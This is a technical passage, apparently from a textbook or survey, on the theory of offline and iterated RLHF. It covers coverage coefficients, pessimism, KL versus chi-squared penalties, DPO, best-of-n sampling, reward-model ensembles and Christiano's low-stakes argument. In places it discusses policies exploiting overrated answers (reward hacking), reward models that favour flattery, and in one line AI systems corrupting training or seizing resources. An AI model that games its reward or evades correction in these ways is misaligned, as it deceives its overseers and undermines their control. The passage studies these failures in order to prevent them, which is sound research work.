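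To see how such coverage works, take the reward model from earlier that scores answers on accuracy and length. Suppose the company collects 100 comparisons between answers that differ by one point in accuracy and not at all in length, and one comparison between answers that differ by one point in length and not at all in accuracy. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each comparison return a number for how much better one answer is, with a standard error of 1. The weight on accuracy then has a standard error of 0.1, because averaging 100 numbers divides the error by ten, and the weight on length has a standard error of 1. For an answer that differs from a reference answer by $\Delta_A$ points in accuracy and $\Delta_L$ in length, the uncertainty of the score is

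$$u = \sqrt{\frac{\Delta_A^2}{100} + \frac{\Delta_L^2}{1}}$$

Say the fitted weights are 1 for accuracy and 0.8 for length. The formula then gives an uncertainty for answers that nobody has judged:

| Unjudged answer, relative to the reference | Fitted score | Uncertainty | Score minus uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 points more accurate, same length | 3.0 | 0.30 | 2.70 |
| Same accuracy, 3 points longer | 2.4 | 3.00 | −0.60 |
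| 3 points more accurate and 3 points longer | 5.4 | 3.01 | 2.39 |

A greedy policy chooses the long, accurate answer because it has the highest score, 5.4. A pessimistic policy, which subtracts the uncertainty from each score, chooses the accurate answer of ordinary length. With 99 more comparisons that vary length, the uncertainty for the long, accurate answer would fall from 3.01 to 0.42, and the pessimistic policy could choose it if the estimated weight on length stayed about the same.

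For any number of features, the same calculation reads

$$u = \sqrt{x^\top V^{-1} x}, \qquad V = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$$

where x lists the feature differences between the new answer and the reference, and $x_i$ lists those between the two answers in comparison i. The matrix V records how much the comparisons varied in each direction. Che illustrates this with points on a plane. If they spread out, they cover both dimensions, but if they gather along a line, they leave the perpendicular direction uncovered.

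The company whose better answers were always one point more accurate and one point longer had this problem. All its comparisons lay along one line, and a short accurate answer differs from a rambling inaccurate one in the perpendicular direction, so the uncertainty of that comparison is infinite.

The choice of reference for measuring scores also matters, because comparisons show only differences between answers. Zhu and colleagues describe two answers that share one feature and differ in another. Comparing them gives no information about the shared feature, however often it is done, so a penalty on each answer's raw score could grow without limit. If scores are measured relative to one of the two answers, the shared feature cancels and the uncertainty is small. They suggest using the most common combination of features in the data as the reference.

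With d features and n comparisons, the loss in their theorem is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$ times a number that measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy's features. This is a great improvement over counting each answer separately, because the number of possible answers no longer appears. But the guarantee can still be weak. With 4,000 features, a plausible size for a language model's last layer, and 100,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.2, which must still be multiplied by the coverage number and an unspecified constant.

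Real comparisons also carry less information than the numbers in the table. A choice between evenly matched answers carries at most a quarter as much as one of those numbers, which at least doubles the uncertainty. If people prefer one answer over 99% of the time because it is 5 points better, the choice carries about 1/38 as much information as one between evenly matched answers, because its result was almost certain beforehand.

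A pessimistic rule that uses features therefore still extrapolates. It relies on the reward model's scores for unjudged answers whose features lie in well-covered directions, so a developer has to decide which features to trust before knowing which answers the data support.

### Tasks with many steps

An AI agent may take dozens of actions before anyone judges the result, and each action affects which situations come next. Good coverage of features is not enough in this setting. Algorithms typically estimate the value of an early action from the estimated value of the situation it leads to, so an error in a later estimate carries back to earlier ones and can grow at each step. Che describes a theorem by Wang and colleagues that assumes the data cover every feature and the value of every policy is a weighted sum of those features. Even then, learning a near-optimal policy can require on the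 order of $(d/2)^H$ records for d features and H steps, which is ten billion records for 20 features and ten steps.

Even all-policy coverage may fail, because the data can include situations that no policy could reach. In Che's example, a cleaning robot's records include times when someone had put it on a shelf. The learner can't distinguish these from situations the robot could reach by itself, and the records distort its estimates. Under stronger assumptions, where both the rewards and the chances of reaching each next situation follow the features, the guarantee returns and pessimism works with coverage of one good policy.

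People often judge only a whole attempt, such as whether an agent fixed a program. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study what this costs when the goal is to maximize the sum of the rewards for the separate steps. Their pessimistic algorithm keeps the square-root rate, with a loss of order

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C^*}{n}}$$

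for n attempts, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of attempts needed for a given guarantee is about H times what it would be if people scored every step, so a ten-step task needs roughly ten times as many. For numerical labels, Ren and Xie prove that no method can avoid the extra factor. Comparisons between whole attempts give the same dependence on H and $C^*$.

If an attempt succeeds only when every step is right, the number of attempts needed can grow as $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps. Suppose each step offers two actions, the actions in the data were picked at random, and only one sequence succeeds. Every correct action appears in half of the records for its step, so the coefficient is only 2. But with 20 steps, an attempt succeeds about once in a million tries, and each failure rules out only one sequence. The records may therefore contain no complete success even when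 the coefficient for each step is low.

### When the features are wrong

Every guarantee based on features assumes that the features capture what matters. Suppose all the answers people judged respected privacy, and the reward model's features are still accuracy and length. An unjudged answer that is 3 points more accurate than the reference but gives out someone's home address gets the same fitted score, 3.0, and the same uncertainty, 0.30, as a harmless answer of the same accuracy and length. Increasing the number of comparisons that test accuracy from 100 to 10,000 would cut the uncertainty to 0.03 and raise the lowest plausible score from 2.70 to 2.97, so the company would become more confident in an answer that still gives out the address.

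Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes this failure, in which coverage is good but the features are wrong, from poor coverage with the right features. Pessimism limits the damage from poor coverage, and suitable new data can fix the problem. Steier advises developers to estimate coverage before relying on a policy and, if coverage is poor, to delay deployment until they can collect more data. When the features are wrong despite good coverage, neither pessimism nor more data removes the error, because the calculated uncertainty does not include it.

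A language model's thousands of learned features capture much more than accuracy and length, and would probably detect a home address. But they fit the theory less well, because Zhu and colleagues assume that the features are known and fixed, whereas training InstructGPT's reward model could change them. For reward models that are not weighted sums of fixed features, their bound on the error includes a term that doesn't shrink to zero, however many comparisons the developer collects. They also note that their pessimistic algorithm may not run directly on a neural network, so developers have to approximate it.

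Comparisons protect against one kind of missing feature. Suppose people give low ratings to every answer about taxes because the subject bores them, and the reward model has no feature for boredom. Lee and colleagues show that a model fitted to the ratings can keep an error that more data won't remove. Fitting the differences in ratings between answers to the same prompt cancels anything that depends only on the prompt. Lee and colleagues also find that using differences can make the estimates noisier, so fitting the ratings directly may work better when the missing part is small.

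All these bounds treat human error as random noise that averages out. If people consistently reward flattery, each new judgment shrinks the penalty on flattering answers, which raises their lowest plausible score. After enough judgments, a pessimistic policy will flatter users as much as a greedy one.

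## Keeping a language model close to its judged data

A language model has too many possible answers to compute a lower confidence bound for each one. Developers usually rely on the KL penalty instead, which keeps the policy close to the reference policy during training. If the judged answers came from the reference policy, a policy that stays close to it will mostly produce answers like the ones people judged.

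With the penalty, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat{r}(y)] - \beta \, D_{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the reward model's score and β is the strength of the penalty. A very large β holds the policy at the reference policy, and a very small one lets it chase the highest scores.

### What the KL penalty misses

Suppose the reference policy writes a certain answer once in a million times, and training raises that to 1%. The KL divergence is then

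$$0.01 \log \frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99 \log \frac{0.99}{0.999999} \approx 0.08$$

Raising a common answer from 50% to 70% also gives a KL divergence of 0.08 nats, but the risks are very different. In 1,000 comparisons, each between two of the reference policy's answers, the common answer would appear about 1,000 times, while the rare answer would have a 0.2% chance of appearing at all.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure coverage in a way that separates the two cases. Their coefficient is the ratio of new to old probability, averaged over the new policy's own outputs:

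$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

| Change in one answer's probability | KL divergence | Largest ratio | Coverage coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% to 70% | 0.08 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| One in a million to 1% | 0.08 | 10,000 | 101 |

The coefficient limits how much the reward model's errors can grow as the policy moves. If ε is the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's outputs, the average error on the new policy's outputs is at most $\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\varepsilon$. Suppose the reward model is right about everything except the rare answer, which it overrates by 10 points. On the reference policy's outputs, ε is only 0.01, because the rare answer comes up once in a million times. After training, it comes up 1% of the time, so the average error is 0.1, which is also the limit the formula gives. For the common answer, the error can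 grow by at most 8%.

Huang and colleagues therefore penalize the *chi-squared divergence*, which is half the amount by which the coefficient exceeds 1. It is about 50 for the rare answer and 0.08 for the common one. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under a KL penalty can make an answer up to $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as before, while the limit under a chi-squared penalty is about $1 + R/\beta$. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

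Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible answers to one prompt. The reference policy writes a decent answer worth 0.5 half the time, and a useless one worth 0 nearly all the rest of the time. It writes each of the other two answers once in 2,000 times. One of these is excellent and worth 1, and the other is useless. If people judge 1,000 pairs, there is a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears. The reward model is then trained without judgments of either one, and it may score the useless answer above the excellent one.

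| β | KL penalty: decent answer | KL penalty: overrated answer | Chi-squared penalty: decent answer | Chi-squared penalty: overrated answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| 0.10 | 87% | 13% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.25 | 88% | 1% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

At β = 0.25, the KL-penalized policy avoids the overrated answer but gives the common but useless answer 12% of the time, because the penalty holds it too close to the reference policy. The policy writes the decent answer at most about 94% of the time, whatever the value of β. Huang and colleagues construct a more elaborate example in which the KL penalty fails badly at every strength.

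### Training on judged pairs without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, so the developer needs no separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

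$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Every policy therefore implies a set of scores, the same ones that served as "implicit" reward models in the generalization tests described earlier. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so Z cancels. DPO puts the remaining term into the formula and adjusts the policy until its implied scores predict people's choices:

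$$\max_\pi \sum \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

Here $y^+$ is the answer people preferred, $y^-$ the one they rejected, and σ turns a score gap into a probability. With β = 0.1, a policy must multiply the ratio of A's probability to B's by 22,000 to predict that people prefer A to B 73% of the time.

DPO takes less computation than ordinary RLHF because the policy doesn't have to generate new answers during training. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that the derivation of DPO makes the two methods equivalent only if the implied scores are right for every possible answer. Training can make these scores accurate only on average, over answers like the judged ones.

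Their proof that this isn't enough uses three answers. Suppose the reference policy writes two equally good answers, each half the time, and never writes the third, so people judge only the first two. With β = 0.1, a policy whose implied scores for both judged answers are too low by 0.05 gives each a probability of about 30% instead of 50%, which leaves about 39% for the third answer. The implied scores are nearly perfect on the judged answers, yet the KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite. The comparisons don't reveal the error either, because the two judged answers still have equal scores. A policy that gave each judged answer 1% and the third answer 98% would fit the comparisons equally well.

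A real language model gives every answer some probability, so the divergence would be finite. If the reference policy wrote the third answer once in a million times, the divergence would be about 4.8 nats. But DPO can move the policy that far from the reference without any evidence about the third answer. For ordinary RLHF with the same β to do so, the reward model would have to score the third answer 1.3 points above the other two.

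Song and colleagues prove that DPO comes close to the best policy if the reference policy covers all policies. It then falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times $C_{\text{all}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C_{\text{all}}$ is the largest ratio that any policy could reach and ε is the mean squared error of the implied scores on the reference policy's answers. No language model comes near meeting this condition, as the count of ten-token answers showed.

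Training against a reward model needs only *local coverage*, meaning coverage of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. The trained policy must do at least as well as the reference policy on reward minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence, and the reference policy has no penalty. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the trained policy can gain at most 2R in reward, so its KL divergence is at most 2R/β. The data doesn't need to cover policies further away than that.

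This argument depends on two features of ordinary RLHF. First, the scores have a limit, which developers often enforce by clipping or rescaling, since an unlimited score could pull the policy anywhere. Second, RLHF computes the KL penalty on fresh samples from the policy being trained, so when the policy starts to write unusual answers, they appear in the samples and raise the penalty. DPO uses only the probabilities of judged answers, so it cannot penalize other answers the policy writes.

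The separation gives RLHF the better guarantee, but it may not be a good one. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL divergence can be as high as 20 nats, while raising an answer's probability from one in a million to 1% requires only 0.08 nats. Song and colleagues acknowledge that probability ratios within such a limit can be exponentially large. They conjecture that KL-penalized RLHF can't achieve a useful guarantee from coverage of a single good policy.

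### Judged data don't confine behavior

Training only on judged pairs, with no reward model to score new answers, doesn't guarantee a policy that keeps to judged cases. As the three-answer example shows, a policy has to spread its probability over all possible answers, but the comparisons determine only the ratios among the judged ones. Several teams have found that DPO in practice often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so the lost probability must go to answers that nobody judged.

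That can be an improvement. Song and colleagues give an example with two features in which the first answer has only one feature, the third has only the other, and the second is halfway between them. The reference policy writes all three equally often. Suppose people prefer the second answer to the first, and training makes it 2.7 times as likely as the first. A policy whose scores are weighted sums of the features must then make the third answer 2.7 times as likely as the second. The probabilities go from 33% each to 9%, 24% and 67%. Both judged answers become less likely, and the unjudged one is the best of the three if the trend holds. In the four-answer example, by contrast, DPO can lower the probability of the judged answers in favor of a useless one. DPO extrapolates in both examples, and the comparisons it trains on aren't enough to determine whether extrapolating will help.

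Developers can restore some control without new human judgments. Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, adds a KL penalty on fresh, unlabeled samples to DPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, HyPO raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% compared with DPO, and lowered its KL divergence from 69 nats to 49. Its win rate was still below that of ordinary RLHF. In a general chat test, DPO lowered a Llama model's score from 8.10 to 7.75 out of 10, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

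### A stronger penalty inside DPO

Huang and colleagues change the penalty instead. Their method replaces the logarithm in DPO with a new function of the probability ratio z:

$$\log z \quad \rightarrow \quad z + \log z$$

The added z comes from the chi-squared divergence. The new method keeps the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can cut an answer's probability to exactly zero, which breaks the formula linking scores to probabilities. To express a one-point preference for A when β = 0.1 and B's probability stays the same, DPO has to make A 22,000 times as likely. The new method has to make it only about nine times as likely.

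If the developer picks β well, the loss compared with any policy $\pi^*$ is, with high probability, at most proportional to

$$e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*} \log |\Pi|}{n}}$$

where n is the number of comparisons and |Π| the number of policies that training could choose from. Only the coverage of the comparison policy appears, as in the theory of pessimism.

Several things weaken this guarantee in practice. The best β depends on the coverage coefficient, which the developer doesn't know, and a safe default for β replaces $C^{\pi^*}$ with its square in the guarantee. The factor $e^{2R}$ grows quickly with the range of true scores, because comparisons between very unequal answers provide little information, and it is about 400 when the range is 3 points. The theorem also requires people's choices to follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can be circular,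 so that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no method can achieve this kind of guarantee, however many comparisons it has.

They tested the method on a model with a billion parameters that summarized Reddit posts. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred its summaries to a baseline's.

| β | Passes through the data | Chi-squared method | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
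| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the first setting, a standard one for DPO, the difference is within the noise. The new method degrades much less when a developer trains for too long or sets β too low, although it also declined after four passes at the higher β. Part of its advantage comes from its stronger penalty at the same β. The two methods nearly tie when each is at its best setting, so the experiment is better evidence of robustness than of higher quality.

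The guarantee also assumes that the judged answers came from the reference policy. Developers often break this assumption by using downloaded comparisons of other models' answers. UltraFeedback, a popular dataset, includes answers from GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't look up. A policy can then stay close to its reference policy without staying close to the judged data.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, present a method that does not need those probabilities. They split the comparisons into separate parts, train a DPO policy on each, and combine the policies by basing each answer's probability on the lowest that any of them assigns it. An answer that one policy makes likely because of a quirk in its part of the data therefore stays unlikely. Their theorem treats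 every prompt and answer as separate, and the number of comparisons it needs grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of answers, so it gives no useful guarantee for a chatbot.

The experiments are more encouraging. After training on UltraFeedback, a Llama model beat its starting version 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% for the chi-squared method. For a Mistral model, the figures were 87.2% and 82.8%. Adding policies can reduce performance because each one then learns from a smaller share of the comparisons. Barla and colleagues found that the win rates of two of their models fell when they used too many.

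### Pessimism when choosing among samples

A developer can also apply pessimism after training, when a system samples several answers and picks one. A later paper with the same lead author, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyzes best-of-n sampling this way. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that its loss compared with a policy $\pi^*$ is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

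$$\frac{C^{\pi^*}}{N} + \varepsilon \sqrt{N}$$

where N is the number of samples and ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's answers. The first term is the risk that no good answer is among the samples, and it falls as N grows. The second is the risk of picking an overrated answer, and it rises. With a coverage coefficient of 16 and an error of 0.01, the sum is smallest at about 220 samples, where it is 0.22. At 10,000 samples it is about 1, which guarantees nothing. The best achievable loss is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$, or 0.04 here, and best-of-n can miss it at every N.

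The trouble is that N has two jobs in best-of-n. It sets how widely the system searches and also how hard it pushes on the reward model's scores. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a chi-squared penalty. Their algorithm draws N answers and uses the scores to compute a cutoff λ. It then goes through the answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to

$$\max\left(0, \frac{\hat{r}(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

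The system returns the first answer it accepts. A higher score makes acceptance more likely, but the top answer doesn't win automatically.

Suppose half of the reference policy's answers score 0.5, one in 1,000 scores 1 by mistake, and the rest score 0. With 1,000 samples, best-of-n returns an overrated answer 63% of the time, as in the earlier example of a flawed reward model. With β = 0.1, the new algorithm's cutoff is about 0.3, and it returns an overrated answer about 0.7% of the time, even if it draws a million samples. Huang and colleagues prove that the algorithm achieves the best possible loss, up to a constant, if the developer picks β well, and that its guarantee never gets worse as the number of samples grows. With a KL penalty instead and the same β, it could take about 22,000 samples to get an answer accepted, against roughly ten for chi-squared.

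In experiments with up to 8,192 samples per question, the pessimistic algorithm's advantage over best-of-n depended on the reward model. With the smallest reward model, best-of-n lowered a Phi-3 model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, by 5.6% relative to taking a single answer, while the pessimistic algorithm raised it by 0.9%. With the largest, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic algorithm by 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, even though the team used the best β for each test. The team suspects that best-of-n was already close to optimal because the tests only marked answers right or wrong. Under such scoring, the best policy gives each correct answer in proportion to how often the reference policy gives it, and no single correct answer needs a large increase in probability.

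### Penalizing the unfamiliar answer

The chi-squared algorithm limits the distribution of selected answers as a whole. Yu and colleagues object that this penalizes all unusual answers equally, even those the reward model probably scores correctly, and so rules out some better answers. Their alternative, *caution*, lowers each answer's score according to an estimate of how unfamiliar it is to the reward model.

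The idea comes from exploration in reinforcement learning, where an agent earns a bonus for visiting situations that it predicts badly. Yu and colleagues turn the bonus into a penalty. They take the numbers that one layer of the frozen reward model computes for an answer, and train a small second network to predict them from the prompt and answer. The training answers are ordinary ones written by the policy, so nobody has to judge them. The small network becomes accurate on familiar kinds of answer and stays inaccurate on others. The final score is

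$$\hat{r}(y) - \lambda \, \| P(y) - T(y) \|^2$$

where T(y) is the reward model's list of numbers, P(y) is the prediction, and λ is the strength of the penalty.

They tested caution on answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the small network only on GSM8K prompts, so the other two tests also measure whether its estimates of familiarity generalize. MATH-500 contains harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard contains difficult reasoning questions, most of them non-mathematical. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any number of samples, followed by the accuracy at 512 samples.

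| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Penalty alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution prevented most of the decline and also reached a higher peak than the reward model. But on the harder tests, ignoring the reward model's score and picking the most familiar-looking answer worked best. The reward model did harm there, and a fixed penalty only partly offset it.

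Some of the gain may come from formatting, because the prompts asked for the final number in a set format. In one of the team's examples, the reward model ranked a wordy, wrong answer without that format first out of 1,000. Caution moved that answer down to 996th and moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. Choosing answers that follow instructions is useful, but it is easier than recognizing faulty reasoning in a well-formatted answer.

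Larger versions of the small network predicted the reward model's numbers more accurately but worked slightly worse, apparently because they also predicted them well for unusual answers. When Yu and colleagues trained the small network to predict the numbers from an untrained random network instead, accuracy at 512 samples never got above 74.9%. So the penalty depends on the reward model's own features, and it may miss novelty that those features don't capture.

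### Asking several reward models

Another sign of uncertainty is disagreement. A developer can train an *ensemble* of several reward models on the same kind of data and lower the score of any answer they disagree about. Some developers take the average score minus a multiple of the variance, and others take the lowest score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that both rules approximate one formula,

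$$-\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

where the average is over the ensemble's scores. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 3 points and two give it 0. The mean is 2.4. The formula gives 2.3 when β is 10, 1.4 when β is 1, and 0.2 when β is 0.1, so it moves from the mean toward the lowest score. The variance rule behaves badly at the last setting. It gives −5.6, although no reward model scored the answer below 0.

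The same formula works for a *distributional reward model*, a single model that outputs a range of plausible scores for each answer, often given as a mean and a variance. This takes less compute than running ten models, but it helps only if the variance reflects how wrong the score is likely to be. Hahami and colleagues warn that ordinary training on comparisons makes the variance less reliable, because it records a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same choice.

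Coste and colleagues (2024) found that pessimistic ensembles reduce reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) reached similar conclusions but noted that members of an ensemble can share failures. For example, if reward models learned from the same raters and all overrate long answers, they will agree about a long answer, so the penalty for disagreement will be small even though they are all wrong.

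### Better answers that the penalty blocks

All these methods can suppress a good answer for the same reason they suppress a bad one. Suppose the reward model in the four-answer example had correctly guessed which rare answer was excellent. With β = 0.05, the KL-penalized policy would have written that answer 96% of the time, for an average value of 0.98. The chi-squared policy would have written it 0.6% of the time, for an average value of 0.50.

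In the paper on training, Huang and colleagues reply that no method could have identified the excellent answer, because the judged data contained neither answer. If the reward model guesses right half the time, the KL-penalized policy also averages 0.50 over the two cases, so the chi-squared penalty removes the risk without lowering the average. But this reply holds only if the reward model does no better than chance. If knowledge from pretraining made it right 80% of the time, relying on it would yield 0.79 on average. The theorems protect against the worst case and don't take such knowledge into account. How much the penalty lowers average performance therefore depends on how well the reward model generalizes to answers that the data don't cover, which varied a great deal in the tests described earlier.

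The penalties are much smaller for improvements that the reference policy already makes fairly often, because these need only a low coverage coefficient. Staying close to the reference policy is therefore a good way to make a model more consistent, but it rarely helps find answers unlike any the model has given.

Caution partly addresses the objection, since it can penalize two equally rare answers differently. Its higher peak on GSM8K means that it saved more correct answers than it blocked. But an answer may be unfamiliar because it is better than anything the policy usually writes, and the prediction error doesn't show whether that is the reason. Yu and colleagues tested questions with fixed correct answers, where a typical-looking solution is often right. Their results are weaker evidence about research ideas or long essays, where the best answer may look unusual.

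A developer can also weaken the penalty, but the right strength varies. In one test on GSM8K, accuracy at 512 samples was 72.5% with a weak caution penalty and 81.0% with a strong one, while on BigBench-Hard using the penalty alone worked best. In the chi-squared methods, the best β depends on the reward model's error and on how well the data cover good policies. The developer can't determine either from the old comparisons. Researchers could tune these settings in the experiments because they had an answer key or a stronger judge. Without one, a developer needs people to judge what the policy writes at each setting.

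## Collecting new judgments as behavior changes

The penalties described so far keep the policy near the answers people have judged. A developer can also collect new judgments on the answers the policy now gives. In *iterated RLHF*, the current policy writes pairs of answers and people compare them. The developer refits the reward model with these comparisons and trains the policy for a while to score higher. The updated policy then writes the next pairs. Christiano and colleagues used this method in 2017, and the endless Pong volley appeared when they collected comparisons only at the start.

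Training against a flawed reward model makes the flaw easier to find. The reference policy produces the overrated answer from earlier once in a million times, so the first 1,000 comparisons will almost certainly miss it. Once training has raised its probability to 1%, another 1,000 comparisons will include it about 20 times. People reject it, its fitted score drops, and the next round of training makes it rare again.

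The new policy wrote this answer 10,000 times as often as the source of the first batch did. Compared with the two batches combined, the ratio is only about 2, because the new policy wrote half of the answers. After five batches of equal size, the policy that wrote the latest one has a concentrability coefficient of at most 5. Training then changes the policy again, so the data always covers the previous round's policy rather than the current one.

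Collecting new judgments corrects overrated answers more reliably than underrated ones. If the reward model underrates an excellent answer, training makes that answer rarer, so people are less likely to see it and correct its score.

### Why fresh batches are worth more

Kim and colleagues, in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyze a version of the loop that applies DPO to a fresh batch of comparisons in each round. They assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that the policy's implied scores are weighted sums of known features. The target is the best policy under a KL penalty. Let r be the distance between the current policy's weights and the target's. Let C(r) be the coverage coefficient of the target when the data come from the worst policy within that distance. It equals 1 when r is zero and can grow as fast as $e^{2r}$.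 After a batch of n comparisons, and leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the new distance is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{C(r)}{n}}$$

Answers from a policy closer to the target provide more information about the target, so each batch makes the next one more informative. Suppose $C(r) = e^{2r}$, the starting distance is 3, and each round has 100 comparisons.

| Round | Distance before | C(r) | Distance after |
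| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.00 | 403 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 56 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4.4 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 1.3 | 0.11 |

If the developer collected all 500 comparisons from the starting policy, the formula would give a distance of 0.90. Reducing the distance to 0.11 would take about 31,500 comparisons from that policy.

In general, a better offline method can't avoid needing this many comparisons. Kim and colleagues prove that for any method that learns only from n comparisons of the starting policy's answers, there is some target for which the expected error is at least on the order of $\sqrt{C(R)/n}$, where R is the starting distance. Such a method can therefore need on the order of $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to get within ε of the target. The on-policy method needs roughly the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C(R)$ comparisons in each round, and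 the number of rounds grows only with $\log(R/\varepsilon)$. Poor coverage therefore makes each batch larger, but it no longer multiplies the $1/\varepsilon^2$ term.

The first batch still has to be big enough. With 40 comparisons per round, the limit after round one would be 3.2, which is farther away than the starting point, so the theorem would not guarantee any progress. Kim and colleagues suggest collecting more comparisons early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters.

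They also trained a Llama model on general chat, with a reward model supplying the preferences. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 32.0% to 41.3% after three passes of DPO over a fixed set of comparisons. With fresh comparisons each round, it reached 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three. The advantage did not appear until the second round, as one would expect, since the first batch comes from the starting policy in both cases.

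Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report a larger saving in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They updated a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and its reward model after every 64 choices. A larger reward model trained on human feedback simulated these choices. With fewer than 20,000 of them, the Gemma model matched what offline RLHF achieved with 200,000. The team expects a 1,000-fold saving at a million choices, but that estimate relies on extending fitted curves well past the data.

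Some of the saving came from choosing more informative pairs for people to judge. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, and 100 small networks predicted which answer in each pair a person would choose. The system then asked a person about the pair on which the predictions varied most. For example, if the task is to label the mood of a comment, a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" reveals much more than a choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." This method can also identify some underrated answers, because an answer with a low average score can still be judged if the networks are uncertain about it, but only if it is among the 16.

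In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) choose which comparisons to ask about from a fixed collection of simulated robot behavior. They look for those that would reveal most about which policy is best, instead of trying to improve the reward model everywhere. On some robot-arm tasks, ten comparisons were enough for good results.

### Christiano's low-stakes argument

If developers can keep collecting judgments, a learned objective may not need to be right in advance about cases far from the examples already judged. Paul Christiano develops this idea for *low-stakes* situations, where people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. For a situation to be low-stakes, AI systems must, among other things, be unable to quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources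 from people.

Christiano's formal goal is for the system's total value to fall short of an aligned model's by no more than

$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$$

An aligned model here is one that does what people want. T is the number of decisions. The stakes, ρ, are the most that the choice of output at any one step can change the expected value, assuming the system behaves well at every later step. The delay, k, is the number of decisions between producing an output and being able to use a policy trained on it. The O means the limit holds up to a constant factor.

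Suppose a help desk assistant's worst answer costs at most 10 dollars more than its best one, and retraining the assistant takes as long as giving 100 answers. With a constant factor of 1, the limits are as follows.

| Answers given (T) | Limit on total loss, in dollars | Limit per answer, in dollars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.10 |

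The guarantee in the first row adds nothing, because no answer can lose more than 10 dollars. But the total loss grows more slowly than the number of answers, so the average loss per answer shrinks toward zero.

Suppose an aligned model takes over from the system at some point. Delaying the takeover by one decision increases the shortfall by the difference between the aligned output and the system's actual output at that step. The whole shortfall is the sum of these differences from the first decision to the last, and none of them is larger than ρ.

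The second step uses a theorem about *online learning*, where a learner updates after each case. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. If the losses are convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no false low points, the learner's total loss over $T$ cases exceeds that of the best fixed parameters by at most the order of $\sqrt{T}$. The theorem holds for any sequence of cases, even one chosen by an adversary, so it doesn't require future cases to resemble past ones.

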